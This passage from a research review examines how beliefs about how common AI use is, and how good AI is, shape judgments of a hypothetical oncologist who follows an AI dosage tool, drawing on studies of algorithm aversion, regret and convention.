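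Agreement scales have their own wording problems. "Many" has no fixed size, so two people who both think 30% of oncologists follow the tool might answer 2 and 5. "Finds it important" is also stricter than approval, since Dr. Jones's colleagues might be happy for him to follow Oncology-AI without finding it important that he does.

### What others do and what others expect

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes **empirical expectations**, which are beliefs about what others do, from **normative expectations**, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. In her account, a social norm involves both. Empirical expectations correspond to the descriptive norm and normative expectations to the injunctive norm, and neither is the person's own opinion. Kornowicz and colleagues give the example of an online meeting where everyone's camera is on, in which participants can see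 what the others do but have to guess how they would judge someone who turned the camera off.

This approach lets researchers check the accuracy of jurors' answers to both questions by surveying oncologists about what they do and what they think others should do.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) asked both kinds of question after a game. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one computer player, which the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, everyone decided how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot. Afterwards, participants used a slider to estimate how much the others had given. The median estimate was 40.8 tokens, and the true median was 41.0. The label made no detectable difference to the estimates.

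The median answer to the normative question was 45.6, but this number is hard to interpret because the paper describes the question inconsistently. It describes the question in one place as how much others thought a person should give, and in another as how much participants thought the group expected of them. A summary of the measures calls it a belief about what one should give. Mutzner and colleagues interpret the result to mean that participants believed others should contribute slightly more than they did, which would be a personal opinion. A participant could easily give a different answer to each version of the question.

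### Paying people to match each other's ratings

In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a method that pays people to report the shared view instead of their own. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is, and they earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. A juror who personally thinks that no doctor should ever follow an AI, but expects most people to find it somewhat appropriate, earns more by answering "somewhat appropriate".

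Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, applied the method to decisions people delegate to AI. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated the 11 ways someone could split £10, in whole pounds, with another person who had no say. Half the participants read that a human made the split, and the others read that the human had delegated it to a language model. Each participant could earn an extra £0.50 for matching the most common answer to one randomly chosen question.

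The researchers scored the four possible answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, then averaged them. Suppose that 100 jurors rate Dr. Jones's decision in this way, and that 20 call it very inappropriate, 40 somewhat inappropriate, 30 somewhat appropriate and 10 very appropriate. The score is:

(20 × −1 + 40 × −1/3 + 30 × 1/3 + 10 × 1) ÷ 100 = −0.13

An equal split got the highest score whether a human or a language model made it. However, every split that gave the other person £7 or less, including the equal one, scored between 0.10 and 0.21 lower when the model made it. In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer, which left both sides with nothing. Their ratings showed no detectable difference between rejections by a person and by a language model. People may therefore have different norms for different things that an AI does, and a general question about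 "using AI" would miss this. Both experiments concern decisions that a person has handed over completely, whereas Dr. Jones received advice and decided for himself.

The method has two drawbacks for a case like his. Participants try to match other participants' answers, so the score reflects what members of the public think the public finds appropriate, not what oncologists think. The bonus can also hide disagreement. If 45% of people find a decision very inappropriate and 40% find it very appropriate, everyone who correctly guesses the most common view will answer "very inappropriate", and the score will be close to −1. Opinion about doctors who follow AI may well be divided in this way.

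### The "subjective norm" in technology surveys

Surveys about technology adoption often measure **subjective norm**, the pressure a person feels from people who matter to them. *Why do I use generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) to seek health information?* defines it as the extent to which people think significant others believe they ought to adopt a technology, which makes it an injunctive norm. Other surveys also include what those people do in the same measure.

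Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Medical Students' Perceptions of and Behavioral Intentions toward Learning Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students at one Chinese medical university and analysed 211 of the 274 responses. Their four items on how peers, teachers, mentors and institutions regarded learning about medical AI deliberately covered both what these people approved of and what they did. Students answered on a six-point scale from "not true of me at all" to "very much true of me".

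The resulting score was hard to distinguish from other beliefs. It correlated at 0.81 with the students' view of how useful medical AI would be in their work and at 0.85 with their intention to learn about it. The scale's four items were less closely related to one another than the whole scale was to these other measures, so it failed a standard test of whether a scale measures something distinct. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. Such a scale may measure some of both norms and perceived quality, so it may not show which matters more.

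Surveys also differ in what their scales measure. In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Austrian physicians reported whether their colleagues consider AI important. Colleagues can consider AI important and still rarely follow its advice, or disapprove of others who do.

### What a "should" question measures

Suppose three jurors all give 6 out of 7 to the statement "Doctors should follow the advice of tools such as Oncology-AI." An engineer agrees because she thinks the tool picks better dosages than doctors do. A nurse agrees because he thinks doctors have a duty to follow their hospital's procedures, however good the tool is. A teacher has no opinion and repeats what she thinks the medical profession expects. If a newspaper reports that the tool is less accurate than people believed, the engineer will probably change her answer, but the other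 two have little reason to.

The difference matters because one belief can change without the other. When Deutchman and colleagues told people that a behaviour was common, people's beliefs about others' approval changed a great deal, but their own moral views hardly changed. A single "should" question would have mixed the two results.

Questions that avoid the word "should" can still combine frequency and quality. Jurors asked whether a tool is "established" or "accepted" would have to decide whether the researcher meant that it is widely used or that it is of high quality. In an interview for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a doctor mentioned both, saying that a tool could help to protect doctors legally if it was "recognized as of high standard" and "widely used".

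If a survey asks the same person about both frequency and approval, the first answer may also influence the second. Someone who has just estimated that 80 out of 100 oncologists follow the tool may feel awkward saying that only 20 approve of it, and so give a higher number. In Geber and Stahel's survey, where each participant answered both kinds of question in the same format, the correlations between the norm measures ranged from 0.40 to 0.73. Part of this probably reflects a real link, since people often approve of what they commonly do. The rest may come from participants trying to be consistent, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

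### Whose practice and whose approval

A question about what "doctors" do leaves each person to decide which doctors it means. One juror may think of all doctors, another of the doctors at her local hospital, and another of good doctors. The last choice is especially troublesome because it mixes quality into a question about frequency, since a juror who thinks poorly of the tool will assume that few good doctors follow it.

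Answers depend on which group participants are asked about. Geber and Stahel's participants thought that discussing digital immortality was more common among social media users (an average of 3.10 out of 7) than in their own social environment (2.40). Their own intentions were also more strongly related to what they thought people close to them did and approved of than to what they thought social media users did and approved of.

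In medicine, the group may be an official body rather than colleagues. Among the 756 respondents to *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 60% said they would adopt AI if guidelines endorsed it, and 25% if their peers had used it successfully. A survey that asked only about colleagues would have missed the guidelines that mattered to most respondents.

### Descriptive and prescriptive advice

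Some AI studies use "descriptive" and "prescriptive" for forms of advice rather than types of norms. In *Just Following AI Orders*, a 2022 experiment, participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. A biased algorithm gave some of them "prescriptive recommendations", which told them what to do. Both clinicians and non-experts who received these recommendations chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Other participants saw "descriptive flags", which pointed something out without recommending an action, and their decisions remained unbiased.

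In Dr. Jones's case, "give 4,500 mg" would be prescriptive advice, and "this tumour is likely to resist the standard dosage" would be descriptive advice. Neither statement is about how many oncologists follow the tool or whether they should. A search for studies of descriptive and prescriptive norms about AI will turn up both senses of these terms, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

### A questionnaire for Ella's case

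The following questionnaire measures four beliefs separately by using the same group of doctors and the same kind of case in every question. It begins, "Some hospitals use Oncology-AI to recommend chemotherapy dosages. Imagine 100 cases at these hospitals in which the tool recommends a different dosage from the one the oncologist had in mind."

| Belief | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | In how many of the 100 cases does the oncologist give the tool's dosage? | 0 to 100 |
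| Accuracy | In how many of the 100 cases is the tool's dosage better for the patient than the oncologist's? | 0 to 100 |
| Personal ideal | Whatever other people think, in how many of the 100 cases do you think the oncologist should give the tool's dosage? | 0 to 100 |
| Others' approval | Now imagine 100 oncologists at these hospitals. How many would approve of a colleague who gave the tool's dosage in a case like this? | 0 to 100 |

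The questions cover only cases where the tool and the oncologist disagree, since matching dosages would not show reliance. They all use the same scale, so the answers are easy to compare. A juror who answers 70 for accuracy and 30 for the personal ideal wants oncologists to turn down a better dosage in at least 40 cases. Her reason is probably something other than how often the tool is right, such as a fear that its rare mistakes would be very dangerous, or a belief that the doctor has a duty to decide personally.

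To keep jurors from adjusting their answers to be consistent, researchers could put the four questions on separate screens in random order. With 800 jurors, about 200 would answer each question first, uninfluenced by the others. Those first answers would serve the same purpose as Bear and Knobe's separate groups, while all four answers together would show how each juror's beliefs relate. Jurors should also answer before they learn that the treatment harmed Ella, since knowing this might lower their estimates of the tool's accuracy.

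A bonus for accurate answers could encourage jurors to think carefully about frequency and others' approval, because researchers can check those answers by surveying oncologists. The personal ideal has no correct answer, so a bonus would make no sense there. The questionnaire would also need a trial run before use. Li and colleagues tried theirs on 34 people and removed two items that failed to distinguish high scorers from low scorers. In the main survey, they repeated three items in different words to catch careless respondents. Based on these checks and a search for suspicious answer patterns, they discarded 63 of the 274 responses.

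## Experiments that change how common AI use appears

A questionnaire might show that jurors who think most oncologists follow Oncology-AI judge Dr. Jones more leniently, but not that the belief causes the leniency. To test this, researchers tell some participants that AI usually makes a particular decision and others that a human usually does, then compare their judgments.

The main experiments of this kind set out to explain **algorithm aversion**, the tendency to avoid an algorithm, or judge it more harshly, compared with a human who performs as well or worse. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some scholars use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others count any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who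 had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it, even when the algorithm had done better.

Most settings where researchers have studied algorithm aversion, such as university admissions, are ones where a human usually decides. When an algorithm errs there, people may be punishing it for being an unusual choice. Bogard (2022) makes this argument in *Three Essays on Norms*, in a chapter written with Suzanne Shu. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) propose much the same idea, which they call "alternate aversion", in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*.

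### The same mistakes by a human and an algorithm

Tariq and colleagues ran two online experiments with American participants, 594 in one and 605 in the other. In the first, a fictional college had assessed applications for ten years using either a human admissions officer or an algorithm. A state commission then tested the officer or the algorithm on the applications of 100 former students, 30 of whom had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of those 30.

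The researchers varied which option was the **convention**, the established way of making the decision, and separately varied which option made the mistakes, creating four groups of about 150 people. The other experiment used the same design but was about quality control at a loudspeaker manufacturer, where a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers.

Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how concerned the commission or company should be about continuing to use the option that made it. Because the two ratings were closely related, the researchers averaged them into one severity score. Participants also rated from 1 to 6 whether the college or company should keep its current option, and chose either humans or algorithms for the next five years. The table shows the severity scores and the percentage who still recommended the option that made the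 mistake.

| Convention | Who erred | Severity, admissions | Severity, speakers | Recommended, admissions | Recommended, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.23 | 4.68 | 55.5% | 48.3% |
| Human | Algorithm | 5.01 | 5.36 | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Algorithm | Human | 4.60 | 4.93 | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 4.91 | 5.16 | 19.3% | 30.7% |

When humans were the convention, participants in the admissions experiment were five times as likely to stand by the human who had erred as by the algorithm. This preference disappeared when algorithms were the convention. In the speaker experiment it reversed, and participants were four times as likely to stand by the algorithm.

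Even where algorithms were the convention, 81% of those who read about the admissions algorithm's mistakes recommended human officers instead. The convention mostly changed how people judged the human. Support for the erring officer fell by 37 points when algorithms became the convention, while support for the erring algorithm rose by less than nine. People also rated the officer's mistakes 0.37 points more severe and the algorithm's only 0.10 points less severe, though in the speaker experiment the two shifts in severity were about equal. If people judged doctors in the same way, the spread of tools like Oncology-AI might increase the blame for a doctor who makes a mistake without one more than it reduces the blame for a doctor who makes a mistake by following one.

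Convention affected recommendations much more than severity ratings, which remained harsher for the algorithm throughout. Tariq and colleagues suggest that people can call a mistake serious without spending anything, but replacing an established system is expensive, so people who dislike algorithms may still advise keeping one that is already in use.

### How the researchers scored the retention question

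The apparent reversal in the retention results of both experiments depends on how the researchers scored the answers. The question always asked about the conventional option. Participants who read that College SY employed Jordan Taylor rated whether it should retain Taylor, even if the algorithm had failed the test. The researchers wanted every score to describe the option that erred, so when the other option had erred, they subtracted the answer from 7. Someone who gave Taylor a 5 after reading about the algorithm's mistakes therefore counted as giving the algorithm a 2, although College SY had no algorithm to retain.

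On the reversed scores, when algorithms were the convention in the admissions experiment, participants seemed keener to keep an erring algorithm (3.03) than an erring officer (2.48). However, the 2.48 comes from people who were asked about the algorithm. On average they gave it 4.52, and 7 − 4.52 = 2.48. Undoing the reversal gives the answers that participants actually chose:

| Should the current option be retained? | It made the mistakes | The alternative made them |
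|---|---|---|
| Human officer (admissions) | 3.62 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm (admissions) | 3.03 | 4.52 |
| Human analyst (speakers) | 3.54 | 5.41 |
| Algorithm (speakers) | 2.77 | 5.12 |

In every comparison, people were more willing to keep a human than an algorithm in the same position, so algorithm aversion did not reverse on this question.

The scoring also changes the meaning of the very large interaction that the paper reports between the convention and who erred. Reversing half the answers turns the interaction into a measure of how far the average original answer lies above the midpoint of the scale. In the admissions experiment, the four original averages add up to 16.31, and four answers at the midpoint, 3.5, would add up to 14. The difference, 2.31 points, equals the interaction. The interaction therefore shows that people lean towards keeping what an organisation already has, but it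 is weak evidence on whether they forgive a conventional option for its mistakes.

The recommendation question does not have this problem, because participants had only two options and rejecting one meant recommending the other. The recommendations are therefore the best evidence in the paper that convention can cancel or reverse algorithm aversion.

The researchers did not preregister a plan for either experiment before collecting data, so readers cannot tell when they decided to average two of the questions and reverse another. The differences in recommendations are too large to depend on these choices, but the results for severity scores could depend on them, because the interaction explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in those scores.

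### What "convention" told participants

To describe the convention, Tariq and colleagues told participants that the option had done the job for ten years, that around 85% of colleges or manufacturers used it, and that they depended on it because the alternative would take a lot of time and resources to build or train. Only the 85% figure describes what others commonly do. Ten years of use suggests that the option works reasonably well, and dependence suggests that it would be hard to replace.

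This bundling leaves at least three explanations for the result. One participant may think worse of an officer who errs when most colleges use algorithms, just because using an officer is unusual. Another may reason that colleges would not have used the algorithm for ten years unless it were better than the officers. She has heard how only one option did on the test, so she uses the convention to guess how the other would have done. A third may think the algorithm is no better than the officers but too expensive to replace. All three would recommend the algorithm, but only the first is responding to frequency itself.

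Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have assumed that the convention was the best-performing option. They did not ask how accurate participants thought either option was, so they cannot tell how many reasoned this way. They also consider the objection that calling one option the industry's choice hints at a "right answer", and reply that real conventions give the same hint. This is a fair defence if the aim is to predict what happens when AI becomes established in a field, but it does not help determine whether frequency matters apart from quality.

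Varying the three claims separately would take eight descriptions. Combined with two possible conventions and two possible culprits, these make 32 groups, so 594 participants would average fewer than 19 per group. A smaller experiment would state only the 85% and report test results for both options. Researchers do something close to this when they vary accuracy as well as commonness.

### Regret about using an AI tool

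The consulting-firm experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues comes closer to testing frequency alone. Their story of a new employee and an unhappy client includes nothing about history, accuracy or cost, and the employee sees only that others in the office "usually" ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The researchers varied the usual practice, the employee's choice, and whether the people observed were colleagues or the employee's superior.

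They preregistered the experiment and recruited participants living in the United Kingdom. After removing people who failed an attention check or rushed through the story, they analysed 245 answers. Participants rated their regret on five items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5:

| The employee's choice | Colleagues usually ask an analyst | Superior usually asks an analyst | Colleagues usually use AI | Superior usually uses AI |
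|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 4.33 | 4.30 | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Asked an analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 | 3.10 | 3.42 |

After adjusting for age, sex and education, people regretted using AI more than asking an analyst, by 1.14 points when asking an analyst was usual and by 0.62 points when using AI was usual. Believing that others used AI therefore removed a little under half of the extra regret.

Participants who had used AI regretted it less if others did too, but those who had asked an analyst felt about the same whether or not that was the usual practice. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, a change of convention mainly hurt the human. One reason may be that Tariq's participants were onlookers, whereas Kornowicz's imagined being the user. Employees may also feel that asking a senior colleague for help is sensible in any office. In written answers, participants most often explained their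 feelings about the choice by saying that an expert produces better work.

Regret was 0.16 points higher when the employee had observed a superior rather than colleagues, but the data are compatible with anything from no difference to about a third of a point. This comparison of overall regret does not test whether a superior's example does more than colleagues' to make using AI acceptable. As a rough test, the averages in the table show that when AI was usual instead of the analyst, the extra regret from using it shrank by 0.48 points if colleagues set the example and by 0.43 if a superior did. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that their story may have made the two sources too similar, and that a superior with clearly higher status might have had more influence.

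### Experiments in which the preference reversed

Kornowicz and colleagues modelled their study on the five preregistered experiments by Bogard and Shu, which found a larger effect. In the medical experiment, 1,168 participants read about a patient called Smith, whose blood sample was tested for a rare condition. They were told that either a doctor or a computer algorithm nearly always analyses such samples, and that Smith chose one or the other. The analysis wrongly cleared Smith, who fell ill weeks later. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much Smith would regret the choice. When doctors usually did the analysis, participants expected 1.72 points more regret if Smith had chosen the algorithm than if Smith had chosen the doctor. When algorithms usually did it, they expected 0.55 points less regret if Smith had chosen the algorithm.

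A follow-up with 548 people also asked whom participants would choose for their own blood test. When doctors were the norm, participants who had read about a failed algorithm were 68 percentage points more likely to want to switch methods than those who had read about a failed doctor. When algorithms were the norm, those who had read about a failed algorithm were 19 points less likely to want to switch.

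In a baseball experiment, 911 participants made a real choice instead of an imagined one. They looked at ten players' records, each with a prediction of the player's future performance. The predictions were identical for everyone, but some participants thought they came from a talent scout and others from an algorithm. After reading that professional teams mostly rely on one or the other, participants chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus, at ten cents for each accurate one. The odds of switching away from the forecaster they had seen were between six and seven times as high when that forecaster was the unusual one. As before, this held for both the algorithm and the scout.

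These experiments also fail to separate how common an option seems from how good it seems. In the medical story, the sentence about what is usual also describes the results as 99% accurate and gives no figure for the alternative, so participants could easily conclude that the usual method was better. In the baseball experiment, everyone saw the same predictions from one forecaster but had to guess how good the other would be.

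Bogard and Shu tried to avoid this difficulty by measuring beliefs instead of changing them. They had 390 people read about two passengers who each missed a flight, one after taking a route suggested by a cab driver and the other after taking one from Google Maps. Participants who thought it was more normal to navigate by Google Maps had a stronger preference for using it on their own next trip. But participants were asked what is "normal", and some may have called Google Maps more normal because they considered it more accurate.

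### Why only some studies found a reversal

Whether the preference reverses depends on *u*, the extra regret from using AI, and *c*, the extra regret from going against usual practice. If asking a human is usual, using AI produces *u* + *c* more regret than asking a human. If AI is usual, using AI adds only *u* and asking a human adds only *c*, so the difference is *u* − *c*. The preference reverses when *c* is larger than *u*, because using AI then produces less regret than asking a human.

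| | *u* | *c* | Difference if human is usual | Difference if AI is usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting firm (1 to 5) | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| Blood test (0 to 6) | 0.58 | 1.14 | 1.72 | −0.55 |

The published differences match *u* + *c* and *u* − *c* to within about 0.02. Converted to the five-point scale, the blood test figures would be 0.39 for *u* and 0.76 for *c*. Going against usual practice therefore added three times as much regret in the blood test story as in the consulting story, while using AI added less than half as much.

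Kornowicz and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger effect of usual practice. The medical and sports stories involve more risk, so people may expect a bad outcome to hurt more. Bogard and Shu also measured regret with a single question, whereas the consulting study used a five-item scale.

The stakes can explain only part of the gap. In another of Bogard and Shu's experiments, Smith pays $10 to enter a football betting pool and fails to win the $1,000 prize. The stakes seem lower than those of a new employee's first report for a client, yet going against usual practice added 0.76 points of regret on the seven-point scale, or about 0.5 on the five-point one, twice the effect in the consulting story. A different regret scale might well record a weaker effect of usual practice, but it is harder to see why it would also record a stronger effect of using AI.

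The wording of the stories is a more promising explanation. "Nearly always", followed by a figure of 99% accuracy, is a much stronger endorsement than seeing a few colleagues who "usually" use a tool. The stories also involved different tasks. Many people may expect a computer to read a blood sample well but doubt that a chatbot can advise a client, and that doubt would raise *u*. If so, how much people regret using AI depends on how good they think it is at the task, which neither study measured.

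Other research suggests that *u* varies a good deal. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine bad outcomes when buying airline tickets, a winter jacket or shares, without telling them what other people usually do. Regret after following wrong advice averaged 4.10 out of 5 when the advice came from an algorithm and 3.96 when it came from an expert, a difference that could be due to chance. The items in their regret measure correlated poorly, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

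### Does regret explain the choices?

Bogard and Shu base their explanation on norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. After a bad outcome, people imagine how things could have gone differently, and this is easier when the choice was unusual. If two drivers pick up hitchhikers and both are robbed, most people expect the driver who normally never does so to feel more regret. On this view, Dr. Jones would feel more regret about following Oncology-AI if few of his colleagues used it, because he could easily picture himself doing what they do. He might avoid the tool because he expects this regret.

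The first step has support outside AI research. The main results of *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, a review and meta-analysis, support the idea that keeping to the status quo reduces regret. Six other studies of the status quo did not qualify for the statistical analysis, but all of them gave the idea at least partial support. Full reversals, where people regret inaction more than action, seem less common. *Norm theory* predicts that people feel less regret about acting when something, such as a change in a weekly target at work, has made action seem normal. *At Least I Tried* reports that such cues reduced regret about acting, but that a full reversal occurred in only one of three scenarios. The consulting study, where the extra regret shrank without reversing, fits this pattern.

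The evidence that regret then drives choices is weaker. In the follow-up blood test experiment, choosing the unusual method raised expected regret, and participants who expected more regret were more likely to want to switch. But expected regret accounted for only about a sixth of the effect of usual practice on switching (0.31 out of 1.88). The rest came from something else, perhaps a belief that the usual method is better. Even that share is uncertain, because the researchers did not assign regret at random. Participants who thought a method was poor might both expect Smith to regret it and avoid it themselves.

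Two studies outside AI give further reason for caution. In an experiment in *The role of emotion regulation in normative influence under uncertainty*, telling people what others did reduced their negative emotions but had no detectable effect on their choices. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated influential experiments on regret and decisions. They could not reproduce an earlier finding that the prospect of regret makes people persist with a failing course of action, or another about how expected feedback affects the risks people take. Knowing that most oncologists follow Oncology-AI might therefore make Dr. Jones feel better about following it without making him more likely to do so.

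### Stories that end badly

Every version of the consulting story ends with a disappointed client, because the researchers needed a failure to measure regret. The study therefore cannot show how people feel about using AI when it works. An employee who used AI against office practice and delighted the client might feel prouder than one who asked an analyst, or might worry about being found out. The study also cannot show how likely people think a failure is, and someone deciding whether to use AI has reason to consider both that likelihood and how bad a failure would feel.

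When asking an analyst was usual, regret after a failure averaged about 4.3 with AI and 3.2 with an analyst, or 3.3 and 2.2 points above the scale's minimum of 1. If, using invented figures, clients rejected 10% of reports written with AI and 20% of those written with an analyst's help, and nobody regretted a successful report, the expected regret would be 0.33 points for AI and 0.44 for the analyst. An employee who wanted to avoid regret would then use AI, even though a failure with AI would feel worse and everyone else in the office asked an analyst.

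Bogard and Shu's vignettes about the blood test, the betting pool and the missed flights also all end badly, and Tariq and colleagues showed participants only mistakes. This limitation is fairly minor for predicting how Ella's family, who know about the harm, will judge Dr. Jones, but more serious for predicting whether oncologists will start to follow the tool.

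## Studies that test commonness and quality together

In the experiments on convention, people told that an option was common could infer that it was good, so a better test would separate commonness from quality.

The most direct study would ask people Bear and Knobe's questions about the average, ideal and normal amounts of AI influence over medical, legal, hiring or military decisions. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so it is unknown how much the average and the ideal each affect judgments about AI.

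Two studies cover parts of the question. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read about a large part held the human less responsible than those who read about a small part (3.87 against 5.56) and the AI more responsible (4.76 against 1.99). Trust in AI differed much less (3.73 against 3.15). The main measures did not include how much AI involvement participants thought was usual or right, so the results cannot show whether people react to a judge who relies on AI more than is normal. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* is about how much AI involvement people would prefer in various tasks, not how much is usual.

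A simpler experiment could still show which account of the two beliefs is correct. Some jurors would learn that most oncologists follow Oncology-AI, and others that few do. Separately, each juror would learn that the tool is accurate, that it is inaccurate, or nothing about its accuracy. The table gives invented figures for how many more jurors in 100 would call Dr. Jones's decision reasonable if they learned that most oncologists follow the tool rather than few.

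| Account | Told the tool is accurate | Told nothing about accuracy | Told the tool is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beliefs add | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The beliefs interact | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Frequency works only by changing beliefs about quality | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The accounts differ only in what they predict for jurors who learn how accurate the tool is.

### An AI clinic or a specialist

*Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) came closest to this design. The researchers first interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona. Most said they would rather see an oncologist than go to an AI lab, even though the interviewer had told them the lab was more accurate.

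The researchers then surveyed 2,675 American adults in early 2021. Participants imagined that their doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea and offered them a choice between a specialist and a clinic where a computer system makes the diagnosis. Eight details of the story varied at random, including one about the AI's quality and one about how commonly it was recommended. In half of the stories, the doctor said that studies in leading journals had proved the AI more accurate than even specialist physicians, while the other half did not mention accuracy. Separately, in half of the stories the doctor had been recommending the AI clinic to all patients for some time, and the nurse had already confirmed available appointments there. In the rest, the doctor offered either option.

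Overall, 47.1% chose the AI clinic. The researchers reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of choosing AI are the share who choose it divided by the share who do not, here 47.1 ÷ 52.9, or 0.89. Proof of accuracy multiplied the odds by 1.48, and presenting AI as the doctor's established choice multiplied them by 1.25. Starting from 0.89, this gives:

- proof of accuracy: 0.89 × 1.48 = 1.32, or 57% choosing AI
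- established choice: 0.89 × 1.25 = 1.11, or 53%
- both, if the effects simply multiply: 0.89 × 1.48 × 1.25 = 1.65, or 62%

These shares are probably too high. The 47.1% is an average over all the stories, and each statement appeared in half of them. If the effects multiply, about 40% of people who heard neither statement would have chosen AI. The share would be 45% among those told only that AI was the established choice, 49% among those given only proof of accuracy, and 55% among those who heard both. These figures are rough, because the 47.1% describes the whole sample, weighted to match the US population, while the odds ratios come from an unweighted analysis of people who had followed the story.

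Proof of accuracy seems to have had the larger effect, but going by the published standard errors, the difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the effects multiply, since Robertson and colleagues report no test of how the statements combined. The accounts disagree about this. If the doctor's habit persuaded patients only by suggesting that the AI was accurate, it should have had little effect on those who had just heard about the studies in leading journals. A test might have been inconclusive anyway, because with about 600 people in each combination, it would have had a good chance of detecting only a large interaction, such as a habit that made no difference without proof of accuracy and multiplied the odds by 1.6 with it.

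The wording about the established choice also described the habit of one doctor, not of doctors in general, and included a recommendation from someone patients trust and an easy appointment. A patient could have chosen Med-X for any of these reasons without thinking about how many people go there. The 1.25 is therefore an estimate of their combined effect, and the effect of commonness alone may be smaller.

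People were about as willing to choose AI for suspected leukaemia as for sleep apnoea, a less serious illness. A promise from their own doctor to explain the result and incorporate it into a final opinion also made no detectable difference. Robertson and colleagues had expected this promise to help, as it might if people objected to AI mainly because it takes the decision away from a human.

### Paying for help with a maze

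In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), participants solved mazes and could pay for help from an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. According to Kornowicz and colleagues, learning that others used the algorithm increased adoption more than learning about its accuracy.

This reverses the order in the diagnosis experiment, but the two results need not conflict. "Many people use it" and "it is usually right" have no common unit, so which has more effect depends on how impressive each message is. Proof from leading journals that an AI outperforms specialists is about as strong as a message about quality can be. The maze participants also had to decide whether the help was worth its price. A statement about accuracy doesn't settle that, but the fact that other people paid for the algorithm suggests they found it worthwhile. If participants reasoned this way, common use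 affected them because it was evidence of quality. They may also have just liked doing what others did, and comparing two messages cannot rule this out.

### Colleagues' doses and an AI's dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Sometimes they saw only the patient's data. At other times they also saw a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, a dose recommended by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a simple explanation.

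The researchers measured how far the doses were from those that doctors chose for the same patients without any extra information.

| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (may be chance) | 0.04 (may be chance) |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

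A shift of 70 ml can be due to chance, because any two groups of doctors will prescribe somewhat differently even with identical information. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did, but the evidence for this is weak. They report no direct comparison between the AI and the peers, and the 20 ml gap between the two shifts is small relative to their standard deviations of 60 to 86 ml.

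The AI also gave the doctors a single number, whereas the chart showed a range of doses, so a doctor could find support in it for many different prescriptions. Intensive-care doctors probably know roughly what their colleagues prescribe, so the chart would often have confirmed what they already meant to do. By contrast, the researchers deliberately picked at least nine of the 24 patients because the AI disagreed with past practice about one or both drugs. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud about sepsis cases while seeing AI recommendations alongside other information, including what peers had done. How much they valued a piece of information depended partly on whether it added to what they already knew, which fits this explanation.

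Common practice may already have shaped the doses doctors chose without help, so the prescribing study does not show that they care little about it. The study also examined how common a dose is rather than how common it is to follow the AI. No doctor saw the chart and the AI's dose together, so the study cannot show how the two combine.

The study does show that attitudes predict reliance poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5, consultants rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.16 and doctors in training at 2.55, yet the AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed. Doctors with a more positive attitude to AI did not follow its advice detectably more closely.

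### Learning from others and fitting in

People can go along with others because they think the others know something (informational influence) or because they want to fit in (normative influence). If Dr. Jones follows Oncology-AI because his colleagues do, informational influence would mean that their behaviour has changed his view of the tool, whereas normative influence could work even if he thinks the tool is poor. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two influences separately in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*.

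In the first experiment, 60 Americans played an assistant physician who had to decide whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, a disease of the bowel. They saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, some human and some AI. The researchers told participants that the symptom and each clinician were right two thirds of the time, and that each clinician had independent information. Participants then chose a diagnosis and said how confident they were. They earned a small bonus for correct diagnoses and for realistic confidence.

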